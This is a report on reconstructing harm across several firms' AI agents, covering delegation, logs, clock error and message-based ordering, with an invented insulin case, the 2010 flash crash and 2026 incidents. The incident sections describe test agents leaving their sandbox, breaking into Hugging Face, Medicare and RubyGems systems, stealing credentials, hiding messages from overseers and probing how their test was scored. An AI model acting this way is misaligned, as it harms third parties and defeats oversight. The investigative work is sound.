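# Tracing the causes of harm from fast AI agent systems that span several organisations

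## What it takes to trace a harm through several firms' AI agents

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans how to carry out a task, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and negotiate purchases, and some of these agents now exchange work with other companies' agents. If such an exchange ends in harm, somebody has to reconstruct the chain of actions before anyone can decide who is legally responsible. This is difficult because the actions ran through several firms' software within seconds, no person watched them, and each firm recorded at most its own part.

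Handoffs between firms went wrong long before there were AI agents. In its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources says that none of the failures it describes is entirely new. It says agents change the speed and scale of the failures and the chance that a human catches one before it compounds.

### Agents, the parties behind them, and their records

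A repeating loop separates an agent from other uses of a language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the full study that the Gradient Institute wrote for the department, does not count a system without the loop as an agent. Inside the loop, the model plans, and surrounding software, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new input. A firm can run many instances of one design at once, each with its own context, so "the purchasing agent" in a record may refer to any of them.

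A tool is a program that the agent may call, such as a database or an ordering system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is one open standard for these calls. Under MCP, a host application coordinates the language model, keeps the conversation, and opens a separate connection to each tool server. Each server is designed to receive only the information it needs, so it cannot read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This helps protect privacy, but it means that the server's owner can later show what the request was but usually cannot show what led to it.

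Agents can call one another through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google launched in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes how an agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and hands over a task without a human brokering the handoff. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists as a benefit that agents can cooperate without revealing their memory, logic or tools to each other. A trading partner therefore sees the message a firm's agent sends, but not the reasons for it.

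It is hard to say how much of this already happens between firms. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations. But it is a press release from the body that hosts the standard, and a firm can support the standard without letting its agents act on an outside firm's output. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 few organisations deliberately connected agents, even internally. In their closest commercial examples, only one side uses an agent. Pactum's agents, for instance, negotiate with people at Walmart's suppliers. Long chains of agents across firms do not yet seem common, but they look like a near-term extension of working systems.

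An agent has up to three parties behind it. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The operator deploys the agent and holds the account it runs under. The principal and operator are often the same, but if a hospital hires a contractor to run its purchasing agent, the hospital is the principal and the contractor is the operator. The model vendor hosts the language model the agent calls. An operator that runs a model on its own machines has no vendor.

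*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an "observability gap" between an AI model's vendor and the victim of an agent's harmful actions. It assumes that the vendor keeps the input, output, time, session identifier and account for every model call, but does not see what the agent then does in the world or what the operator did to the text beforehand. The victim sees the harmful actions, but not which vendor or account is behind them. One of the paper's illustrations is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

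Authority reaches an agent by delegation: a grant of authority for a task, which the agent may pass on to other agents. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes several forms. A delegation can be unconditional, or hold only under stated conditions (say, only for data in the EU), or extend only a fixed number of steps down the chain, or require the approval of several principals. In the scheme that *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes, authority narrows at every step:

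$$S(p_i) = S(p_{i-1}) \sqcap S_{\text{role}}(p_i)$$

Here $S(p_i)$ is what the $i$-th party in the chain may do, and $\sqcap$ gives the overlap between what the previous party was allowed to do and what the new party's role permits. If a pharmacist may order any drug up to €20,000 and passes the task to an agent whose role covers only insulin, that agent may order insulin up to €20,000. Infrastructure outside the agent does the calculation, so the agent cannot widen its own permissions. This design describes how delegation should work, but a real chain may not track permissions this way.

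The evidence left after a harm is mostly logs, which are lists of events that individual systems store. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introduction to an open-source toolkit for recording what software does, shows a typical entry with a date, a time, an identifier, and a note that a request for a web page had begun. Such entries usually lack the context an investigator needs most, such as what made the request. A trace adds this context by linking entries to show which operation triggered which. When a customer loads a page, the gateway, the backend service and the database each record their own operation, and the trace arranges these operations under the request that started them.

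Firms mostly keep records of their agents' actions to find bugs or send bills. Dedicated logging means recording more than these tasks require, as the agents act, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened.

### An invented case: the insulin order

The following case is invented, its firms and timings included, and serves as the running example.

| Time | Whose agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
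| 10:00:00.100 | Forecasting firm | Sends the hospital's purchasing agent an estimate of demand |
| 10:00:00.240 | Hospital | Cuts its insulin order |
| 10:00:00.310 | Distributor | Cancels the delivery |
| 10:00:00.355 | Carrier | Reassigns the van |
| Next morning | (none) | A ward runs out of insulin |

The sequence from the estimate to the reassignment takes 255 milliseconds. Nobody had the whole table at the time, because each firm has only its own log. An investigator must assemble the rows from four systems, each with its own clock.

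The carrier says its agent reassigned the van because the distributor's agent had cancelled the delivery, but the distributor says its agent cancelled because the carrier had no van available. The timestamps seem to support the carrier, since the cancellation is stamped 45 milliseconds before the reassignment. But the stamps come from different clocks, and a log entry shows when a system recorded an event, which may be later than when the van stopped being available. The carrier's account also doesn't explain why the whole delivery was cancelled when the hospital had only reduced its order.

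If the cancellation came before the van went, the hospital's cut and the forecast behind it may well belong in the explanation. If the van went first, the ward might have run out even with a full order and a perfect forecast.

An August 2026 opinion column in the Observer imagines a similar chain a few years in the future, running from a diagnostic agent through a prescribing agent and a pharmacy to a drone that delivers the wrong drug. There, too, every firm can show what its own system did, but none has a record of what passed between the systems.

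### Four questions, and a fifth to keep apart

An investigation of the insulin case has four things to find out:

1. What happened, and in what order?
2. Under whose authority did each agent act?
3. Who ran each agent?
4. Which action made the difference?

Evidence that settles one of these questions may not settle the others. If the four logs were merged and every clock were perfect, investigators could see that the hospital's agent cut the order at .240, but not whether anyone had authorised an agent to cut insulin orders by that much. For that, they would need a record of the delegation. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), warn of an "accountability vacuum" in long delegation chains, where the person whose wishes started the task is many steps away from the agent that acts and cannot reasonably audit everything in between. They want the system to keep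 an unalterable record of who delegated what to whom.

Investigators need to establish which account the agent ran on as well as whether the hospital pharmacy approved the cut, because neither fact proves the other. Reid and colleagues treat the two together as "principal attribution", and describe how it fails even inside one organisation, when several people's agents share a service account or when one agent serves many people and nobody logs whom each task was for. Once several firms take part, it seems better to separate authority from operation, because the principal can produce the mandate but the operator or the model vendor has the account records. A firm may also not know whom to ask. Anita Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog in June 2026, points out that when agents choose other agents at runtime, a company may not know which ones worked on its behalf.

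Causal attribution means establishing which actions changed the outcome, and by how much. A full chronology is not enough to establish this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a team of agents in which one makes a planning error, another acts reasonably on the corrupted result, and a third only reveals the defect when it runs the final check. All three appear in the trace, which may support several explanations.

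*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) distinguishes records by what they allow an auditor to do. At the first level, an auditor can recover the steps behind a decision and put them in order, which most monitoring tools already make possible. At the second, someone can rerun a specific step with a different action while keeping everything else the same, including any random outcomes. According to the paper, causal attribution requires the second kind of record. In the insulin case, a log of the morning's events can't show whether the distributor's agent would have cancelled if the hospital had not changed its order, because the hospital did change it.

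Reid and colleagues describe three ways causal attribution can fail. The record may be incomplete or fragmented, it may be complete but the decisive step hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step because the harm grew out of many individually reasonable actions. They consider better record-keeping a remedy for the first two. That is too hopeful for the second, where the record is already complete, unless better record-keeping includes keeping whatever is needed for a re-run.

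The fifth question is who should be blamed or pay, and answering the other four does not settle it. Suppose the hospital's cut did make the difference. The hospital may still have had good reason to rely on the forecast, its contract may put the risk of a bad estimate on the forecasting firm, and the distributor may have had a duty to query a sudden drop in orders for an essential drug. These are matters of contract, law and professional standards, and people who agree on exactly what happened and when can disagree about them. Srinivasan argues that a court still needs a record of what passed at each handoff, because without one it has no evidentiary basis for dividing fault.

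Accident investigators have long worked with this separation. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) explains what happened and why, but its *Purpose of safety investigations* states that its function is not to apportion blame or provide a means of determining liability. The bureau's *Aviation safety investigation in Australia* connects this approach to Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, and gives the practical reason that it keeps safety information flowing. The separation is never complete, and the bureau admits that its findings can imply criticism. Still, the reason applies with some force to agents. As the Observer column notes, a record that traces the handoff also assigns blame, so every company in the chain has a motive not to build one.

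### Who can see what

The number of questions about a harm that a firm can answer by itself depends on whose agents took part. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. It can log every action, give each running instance its own identity, and tie that identity to a named person. If the hospital did its own forecasting, purchasing and delivery, it could reconstruct the whole morning from its own records, and no outsider could withhold any of them. The work might still be laborious, because the reasons for a decision are spread across the contexts of several agents and no single log contains them all.

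In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under rules that they negotiate among themselves or accept from an intermediary such as an online marketplace. Each firm can see its own agents and the messages exchanged with other firms, but it cannot inspect the design, configuration or running state of a partner's agent, and the firms' logs are not linked by default. The rules can partly make up for this by requiring identities that every participant can check and a shared tamper-evident record, in which later changes or deletions can be detected. They can also require each firm to sign the entries for its own agents, though a signature proves only that the firm stands by the entry, not that the action took place.

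Open environments have no common rules. An agent deals with unknown counterparties over the public internet, and its operator may not know which principal is on the other side, or even whether the other side is an AI agent. Nobody has the authority to issue identities that everyone must use. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

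A firm can also be wrong about whether its system involves other organisations. Reid and colleagues caution that a customer-service system built for human customers stops being a one-organisation system as soon as a customer uses an agent to communicate with it. Part of the chain then runs on software whose records the firm does not hold, and the firm may not learn this until it looks for them.

The insulin case falls between the settings. If the hospital has a contract with the distributor, and the distributor has one with the carrier, these firms know each other's names and can write to each other's lawyers. But unless the contracts cover the agents' records, no firm has to keep the entry that would settle the dispute over the van. The forecasting firm and the carrier, at opposite ends of the chain, may have no agreement with each other.

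## How the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion was traced

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days but could not tell whose agents were responsible. OpenAI did not realise the agents were its own until 20 July, a week after the activity at Hugging Face had stopped.

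This is probably the best-documented case of tracing agents' actions across companies. It was easy in one respect, because OpenAI was the principal, operator and model vendor, and so held records that might ordinarily be split among three companies. All the agents were OpenAI's and passed through other companies' systems, whereas in the insulin case one firm's agent acted on another's.

### From intrusion to attribution

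The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August and from two accounts by Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | OpenAI's agents reach the public internet |
| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | First agent action that Hugging Face later recovers |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's production systems |
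| 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Last recovered action |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems |
| 20 July | The two companies compare findings and connect the incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the connection |
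| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes its technical timeline |

The accounts differ slightly on dates. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, relies on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference and puts the first contact between the companies on 16 July instead of 17 July. OpenAI dates the start of the incident from its agents' access to the internet, and Hugging Face dates it from the first action it could recover.

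According to OpenAI, agents had also been attacking its own infrastructure, but these attacks played no part in the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. The attacks on OpenAI, not the intrusion, set off the alert on 19 July that started the investigation. Without them, the company might have taken much longer to investigate.

On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files from an online storage account that the agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced, and learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion. The credentials alone wouldn't prove much, since more than one intruder can get hold of the same leaked credential. But Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same storage account and the hostname of an OpenAI server, and the three matches together made a strong case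 that the agents were behind the intrusion.

The companies had been in touch three days earlier, but neither had made the connection. If Hugging Face already had the hostname by then, nobody recognised its significance. The match came about because OpenAI asked for help with a different problem and Hugging Face answered. Chocron and colleagues have since proposed a protocol for matching an agent to a vendor's account, which would make such matches depend less on chance.

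### What each party could see

By 16 July, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and a reconstructed timeline. It knew which credentials the intruder had touched and could separate real damage from decoys, but it still did not know which model the agents ran on. Hugging Face said in its disclosure that this could have been a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model. If it was an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, there might have been no vendor to ask.

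Hugging Face was also slow to put its own evidence together. Several of its security systems produced warnings during the intrusion, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, but nobody combined them at the time.

The agents also used services that neither company controlled. They worked from a computing environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, and stored files in a user's account at a provider that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the agents had used a customer's service and had not compromised Modal's platform (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI likewise found no sign of harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of that one account. To these providers, the activity would have looked like a customer running code and a user storing files, both of which are routine.

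OpenAI could see the most, because it had the agents' transcripts and the logs of its research systems. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity that responders traced to an ExploitGym evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken over an internal software service, and OpenAI shut it down. The agents had been using that service to leave each other messages, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise this or understand why it mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

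One company could therefore see who had been attacked but not which operator was responsible, while the other could see that agents were misbehaving but not whom they had harmed. Once both were investigating, they matched their records in a day.

### The records behind 17,600 actions

Hugging Face eventually recovered about 17,600 actions, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The actions span nearly 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds. The pace was uneven. According to noze, there were 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July, when the average gap fell to 11 seconds.

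Hugging Face traced the intrusion mainly through logs that the agents had left in the outside computing environment, according to the company's summary, quoted in Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It matched these logs to individual commands and to the agents' submissions to the evaluation, then compared them with records from its own servers. This comparison matters because the outside logs came from a machine that the intruder had controlled, though signed records would have offered a firmer check.

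Nobody had kept those outside logs for Hugging Face's benefit. Its staff retrieved some of them while fighting off the intrusion. Nearly 5,000 of the recovered actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the time when, by OpenAI's account, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Without the outside logs, Hugging Face would probably have lost most of the record of this early activity. The 17,600 actions are only those it could recover, so the true number may be higher.

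OpenAI's investigators were also lucky that the storage account still held the credentials when they reached it, and OpenAI preserved the files before removing them from public view. A third set of evidence survived because a security firm's automated monitoring happened to detect two public repositories where the agents were leaving files. The firm retrieved 510 of 544 items, according to its account in *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media. The upload times cover eight hours and 36 minutes, about 8% of the campaign, and the firm could reconstruct parts of the operation during that period command by command. It found signs that the agents were trying to pass their test, but nothing in the tools themselves distinguished them from those of an intruder with much wider aims.

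The records were hard to read because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after decoding the traffic. There was also too much data to work through by hand, so Hugging Face had AI models build the timeline, decode the data and list the affected credentials. In its July disclosure, the company estimated that this took hours rather than the usual days.

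Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator pasting in attack commands from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. A firm without the hardware or staff to run such a model would have been stuck, or at least much slower.

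### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI also let in three outside researchers, who spent six days at its offices over three visits. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August.

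With this material they could answer questions that Hugging Face could not. Hugging Face's July timeline refers to "the agent" in the singular, but METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that had been in contact with one another, of which about 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face inferred that the agents aimed to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked. Hugging Face's inference was reasonable given the files the agents had gone after, but the same actions fit both explanations.

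OpenAI set most of the limits on METR's access. It chose the period in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though it stands by its findings. OpenAI's own inquiry was outside the scope, so METR's report does not independently confirm how the two companies made their match on 20 July.

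METR's data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and the researchers obtained a fuller set only after pointing out gaps in an earlier draft. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were unreliable in places, though only on a small scale.

Three people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in the time they had, so they too relied on AI. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, says in the Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the models doing the analysis were "very credulous" and often took the agents' reasoning at face value. Hugging Face had used AI for work that was easier to check, because investigators can compare a decoded file or a reconstructed command with a server log. No server log records why an agent did something.

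### Two cases that took longer

OpenAI's agents caused two other incidents that year that took months to trace. In the first, an agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates this to 18 June, while Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates it to the early morning of 19 June. The dates differ because Information Age uses Australian time.

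Here the search started from the agent rather than the victim. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. It discovered the Medicare access on 11 August, according to TechRadar, and had documented it by 12 August, according to Information Age. It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the access and 30 days after discovering it.

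OpenAI emailed its notice to a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it almost 36 hours later. It took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the Prime Minister, complained about the delay but also said that investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the access. Because those systems had missed it, the government depended entirely on OpenAI to find and disclose the incident.

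In September the Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contacts with three other public bodies' websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But according to a timeline that Information Age published on 1 December, drawn from almost 100 pages of correspondence tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

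RubyGems, a public repository of software packages for the programming language Ruby, had the opposite problem. Its maintainers knew at once that they were under attack and had the malicious packages as evidence, but did not know who had sent them. The first few packages arrived on 5 May, and more than 2,000 followed on 11 and 12 May, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. The maintainers closed new sign-ups for four days.

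Four months later, on 11 September, an outside nonprofit called the Nightingale Collective published a report that attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* sets out the evidence. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or author field, which is suggestive, although anyone can type those letters. The stronger evidence was that the RubyGems agents had retrieved 49 of the same files, by the same methods, as the agents in an earlier incident on a little-known German wiki. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds this resemblance the most convincing evidence because OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

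OpenAI then also confirmed the RubyGems activity and described the agents' tasks as benign. The agents had also tried to steal users' access keys. The RubyGems team found no evidence that they had succeeded, but the researchers could not rule it out. Willison points out that OpenAI either failed to find the incident in its own logs or found it and didn't tell RubyGems. OpenAI could have missed it even though its review had found the Medicare access a month before, because that review may not have covered the May runs.

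| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity began | 9 July | 18 June | 5 May |
| Victim noticed | By 13 July | Not before OpenAI's notice | By 12 May |
| Who made the link | Both companies together | OpenAI, from its logs | Outside researchers |
| Victim could name the source | 20 July | 10 September | By 11 September |
| Days from start to attribution | 11 | 84 | About 129 |

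The Hugging Face case was the quickest of the three, and the only one in which the victim and the operator were both investigating and willing to share what they found. Three cases support only tentative conclusions, particularly as all of them arose in one company's testing and research, where that company could search the agents' records itself. The sample also excludes untraced incidents.

### From who to why

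Identifying OpenAI established who ran the agents, but not why they behaved as they did. In the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such episodes and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. It had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

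The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises METR's proposal. Investigators would first establish which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the causes of the behaviour in how the company had trained the models. As with the insulin order, logs of the incident alone would not be enough for this, and METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

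METR's August investigation covered much of the first part and little of the second. OpenAI reports that the model mainly responsible was in training during the weeks when earlier agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. It may have learned this behaviour in training, but METR could not pursue that lead because the incidents during training were outside its scope.

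## Speed and the order of events

A cause has to come before its effect. If investigators can show that the carrier reassigned the van before the distributor cancelled the insulin delivery, they can reject the carrier's claim that the cancellation caused the reassignment. The opposite order wouldn't prove the carrier right, because an earlier event may have nothing to do with a later one.

Speed makes the causes of harm harder to trace in three ways. Events can happen closer together than the error of the clocks that time them, so their recorded order may be wrong. Better clocks help with this problem but not with the other two. A harm can be over before anyone thinks to save the evidence, and incidents can arrive faster than investigators can work through them.

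### Why timestamps mislead

The actions that Hugging Face recovered were 22 seconds apart on average, and most computer clocks are accurate enough to put events that far apart in order. The cancellation and the reassignment are 45 milliseconds apart, so their order is much harder to establish.

Most computers keep time with a quartz crystal, and no two crystals run at exactly the same rate. Leslie Lamport's 1978 paper *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* put the typical error at around one part in a million, or about 86 milliseconds a day. Computers correct their clocks against a reference clock over a network, but the delay varies, so some error remains.

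Suppose the times in the insulin table are the true ones, the carrier's clock is perfect and the distributor's clock runs 80 milliseconds fast. The distributor cancels at .310 but logs the cancellation at .390. The carrier reassigns the van at .355 and logs .355. In the merged logs, the reassignment appears 35 milliseconds before the cancellation that caused it, so it looks like the cause of the cancellation.

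The error can also be in the opposite direction. If the logs read .310 and .355 and the distributor's clock was 80 milliseconds slow, the van did go first.

How far apart two timestamps must be depends on how wrong each clock may be. Let $t_a$ and $t_b$ be the recorded times of two events, and let $\varepsilon_a$ and $\varepsilon_b$ be the largest possible errors of the two clocks. The timestamps settle the order only if

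$$|t_a - t_b| > \varepsilon_a + \varepsilon_b$$

since the event that looks earlier may have happened up to $\varepsilon$ later than its timestamp, and the other up to $\varepsilon$ earlier. If each firm keeps its clock within 50 milliseconds of true time, the gap has to exceed 100 milliseconds. The forecast passes this test against everything that followed it, and the hospital's cut passes it against the reassignment, 115 milliseconds later. But the cut and the cancellation are only 70 milliseconds apart, and the cancellation and the reassignment only 45. The clocks therefore fail on exactly the events that the firms are arguing about. To settle the argument over the van, both clocks would have to be accurate to better than 22.5 milliseconds.

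### Ordering events by messages

Lamport's answer was to define order without using clocks at all. He treats each system as a process, meaning a sequence of events whose internal order is known, and counts sending or receiving a message as an event. Event $a$ happened before event $b$, written $a \to b$, in these cases:

1. Both belong to the same process, and $a$ comes earlier in its sequence.
2. One process sends a message in event $a$, and another receives that message in event $b$.
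3. There is some event $c$ such that $a \to c$ and $c \to b$.

If neither $a \to b$ nor $b \to a$ holds, Lamport calls the events concurrent. No chain of messages ran from one to the other, but they might have happened a minute apart.

If the carrier's log shows that its agent received the distributor's cancellation notice and then reassigned the van, the distributor cancelled before the reassignment, which settles the argument over the van. The distributor must have cancelled before it sent the notice, and sent the notice before the carrier received it. This holds even if both clocks are an hour wrong. It does assume that neither log was falsified and that the two firms can tell they recorded the same message.

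Investigators can also use messages to estimate how far apart two clocks are. Suppose the distributor's log records the notice leaving at .390 and the carrier's log records it arriving at .335. A message can't arrive before it leaves, so the distributor's clock must be at least 55 milliseconds ahead of the carrier's. If the carrier then sends an acknowledgement at .340 by its own clock, and the distributor logs its arrival at .432, the distributor's clock is at most 92 milliseconds ahead. Investigators can place any other entry in the distributor's log from around that time on the carrier's clock, to within a window of 37 milliseconds, even if no message connects that entry to the carrier.

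Software can record the order of events as it runs. In Lamport's scheme, each process keeps a counter, raises it between events and attaches its value to every message. A process that receives a message raises its own counter above the attached value. If $a \to b$, then $a$ has a lower counter value than $b$.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose each counter starts at zero and goes up by one per event, counting an action and the message that announces it as a single event. If the carrier reassigns the van without having heard from anyone, that event gets a 1. The distributor's cancellation gets at least a 5, because it comes at the end of a chain that started with the forecast. The two events may have no connection, but someone comparing the numbers could think that the reassignment came first and perhaps prompted the cancellation.

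Vector clocks remove this ambiguity. Anderson (2007), in *The meaning of “time” in a distributed system*, dates them to work by Mattern in 1989. Each process keeps a list of counters, one for every process in the system, and follows these steps:

1. At each of its own events, it adds one to its own counter.
2. When it sends a message, it attaches the whole list.
3. When it receives a message, it compares the attached list with its own, keeps the larger number in each position, and adds one to its own counter for the receipt.

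Then $a \to b$ exactly when no number in $a$'s list is larger than the matching number in $b$'s list, and at least one is smaller. If each list has some number larger than its match in the other, the events are concurrent. With the counters in the order forecaster, hospital, distributor, carrier, the insulin case could produce any of these records:

| What happened | List at the cancellation | List at the reassignment | Result |
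|---|---|---|---|
| The carrier received the cancellation, then reassigned the van | (1, 2, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 2, 2) | Cancellation first |
| The distributor learned that the van had gone, then cancelled | (1, 2, 3, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | Reassignment first |
| Each acted before hearing from the other | (1, 2, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | Concurrent |

Neither firm has raised the possibility in the last row, which is that the events were concurrent. If they were, both firms' explanations are wrong, at least as far as the recorded messages show.

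Lamport describes $a \to b$ as meaning that it is possible for $a$ to affect $b$, so no implementation of happened-before can show that $a$ did affect $b$. For example, the carrier's agent may have received the cancellation and ignored it because it had already found a better-paid load for the van. Working out whether the message made a difference takes a different kind of evidence.

The relation also covers only the messages that the system records. Lamport gives the example of a person who makes a request on one computer and then phones a friend in another city, who makes a request on a second computer. The system may place the friend's request first because it has no record of the call. Agents can have such side channels too, like the internal service that OpenAI's agents used to leave each other messages.

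A firm cannot add vector clocks after an incident, and they work only if every system passes them along. Each clock also needs an entry for every participant, which is awkward if agents pick new partners as they go. For most investigations, matching message identifiers in ordinary logs seems more realistic.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of a fast harm with many parties is the brief fall in US share prices on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Indices that were already down more than 4% dropped a further 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. The SEC investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) because the trouble involved both shares and futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a later date.

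The two agencies had powers that nobody tracing an AI agent is likely to have, but the job was still huge. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) quotes the SEC as saying it analysed data on more than 19 billion traded shares, plus the best quotes for over 7,800 securities on each exchange at every millisecond of the day. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that some 250 firms had traded the main futures contract, the E-mini, in the hour under investigation. The regulators suspected that activity in one market had led the others, so they had to compare times across markets as well as within them.

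The SEC and CFTC published their preliminary report 12 days after the flash crash of 6 May 2010. *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010) announced the final report on 1 October, 148 days after the crash.

The official explanation starts with a mutual fund company that began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. to protect shares it already held. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms bought contracts and traded them rapidly back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster. The fall in prices then spread from futures to shares.

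CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, disputed this account. It pointed out that the fund company had made more than half of its sales while the market was rising again, and that other traders couldn't see how large its whole order was. Sales made during the recovery can't have caused the fall, but the company also sold tens of thousands of contracts before prices reached the bottom, and those sales could have caused it.

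In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with fraud and manipulation. They alleged that on 6 May 2010, among other days, he had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing, to make it look as if many people wanted to sell. They said this had contributed to the conditions behind the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. His plea established that he had broken the law, but not how much he had contributed to the crash. He had switched off his main program minutes before prices hit bottom, and critics of the charges doubted that one man's orders could have mattered so much.

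The official explanation of the 2010 crash had not included him. Investigators could consider his role only by looking at cancelled orders, which do not appear in a list of completed trades. In the dispute over the fund company, by contrast, the parties largely agreed on who sold what and when but disagreed about which sales caused the crash, so more precise timestamps would not have resolved their disagreement.

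### Clock rules and the Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2010 regulators had no consolidated order data readily available, as Gensler (2023) recalled as SEC chair. The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body kept audit trails that differed in scope, format and completeness. Three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a single record for the whole market, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It adopted the rule in 2012, but the exchanges did not report that the system was fully in place until July 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

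Firms that report to the CAT must keep their clocks close to the atomic clock of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The CAT NMS Plan's *Standards for Self Reporting Deviations of Clock Synchronization Standards to FINRA CAT* (2025) gives these limits:

| Clock | Largest permitted error | When the firm must report a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange, automated events | 100 microseconds | Outside the limit for at least one second |
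| Broker, automated events | 50 milliseconds | Off by 100 milliseconds, or outside the limit ten times in 24 hours |
| Broker, manual orders | 1 second | Off by 2 seconds, or outside the limit ten times in 24 hours |

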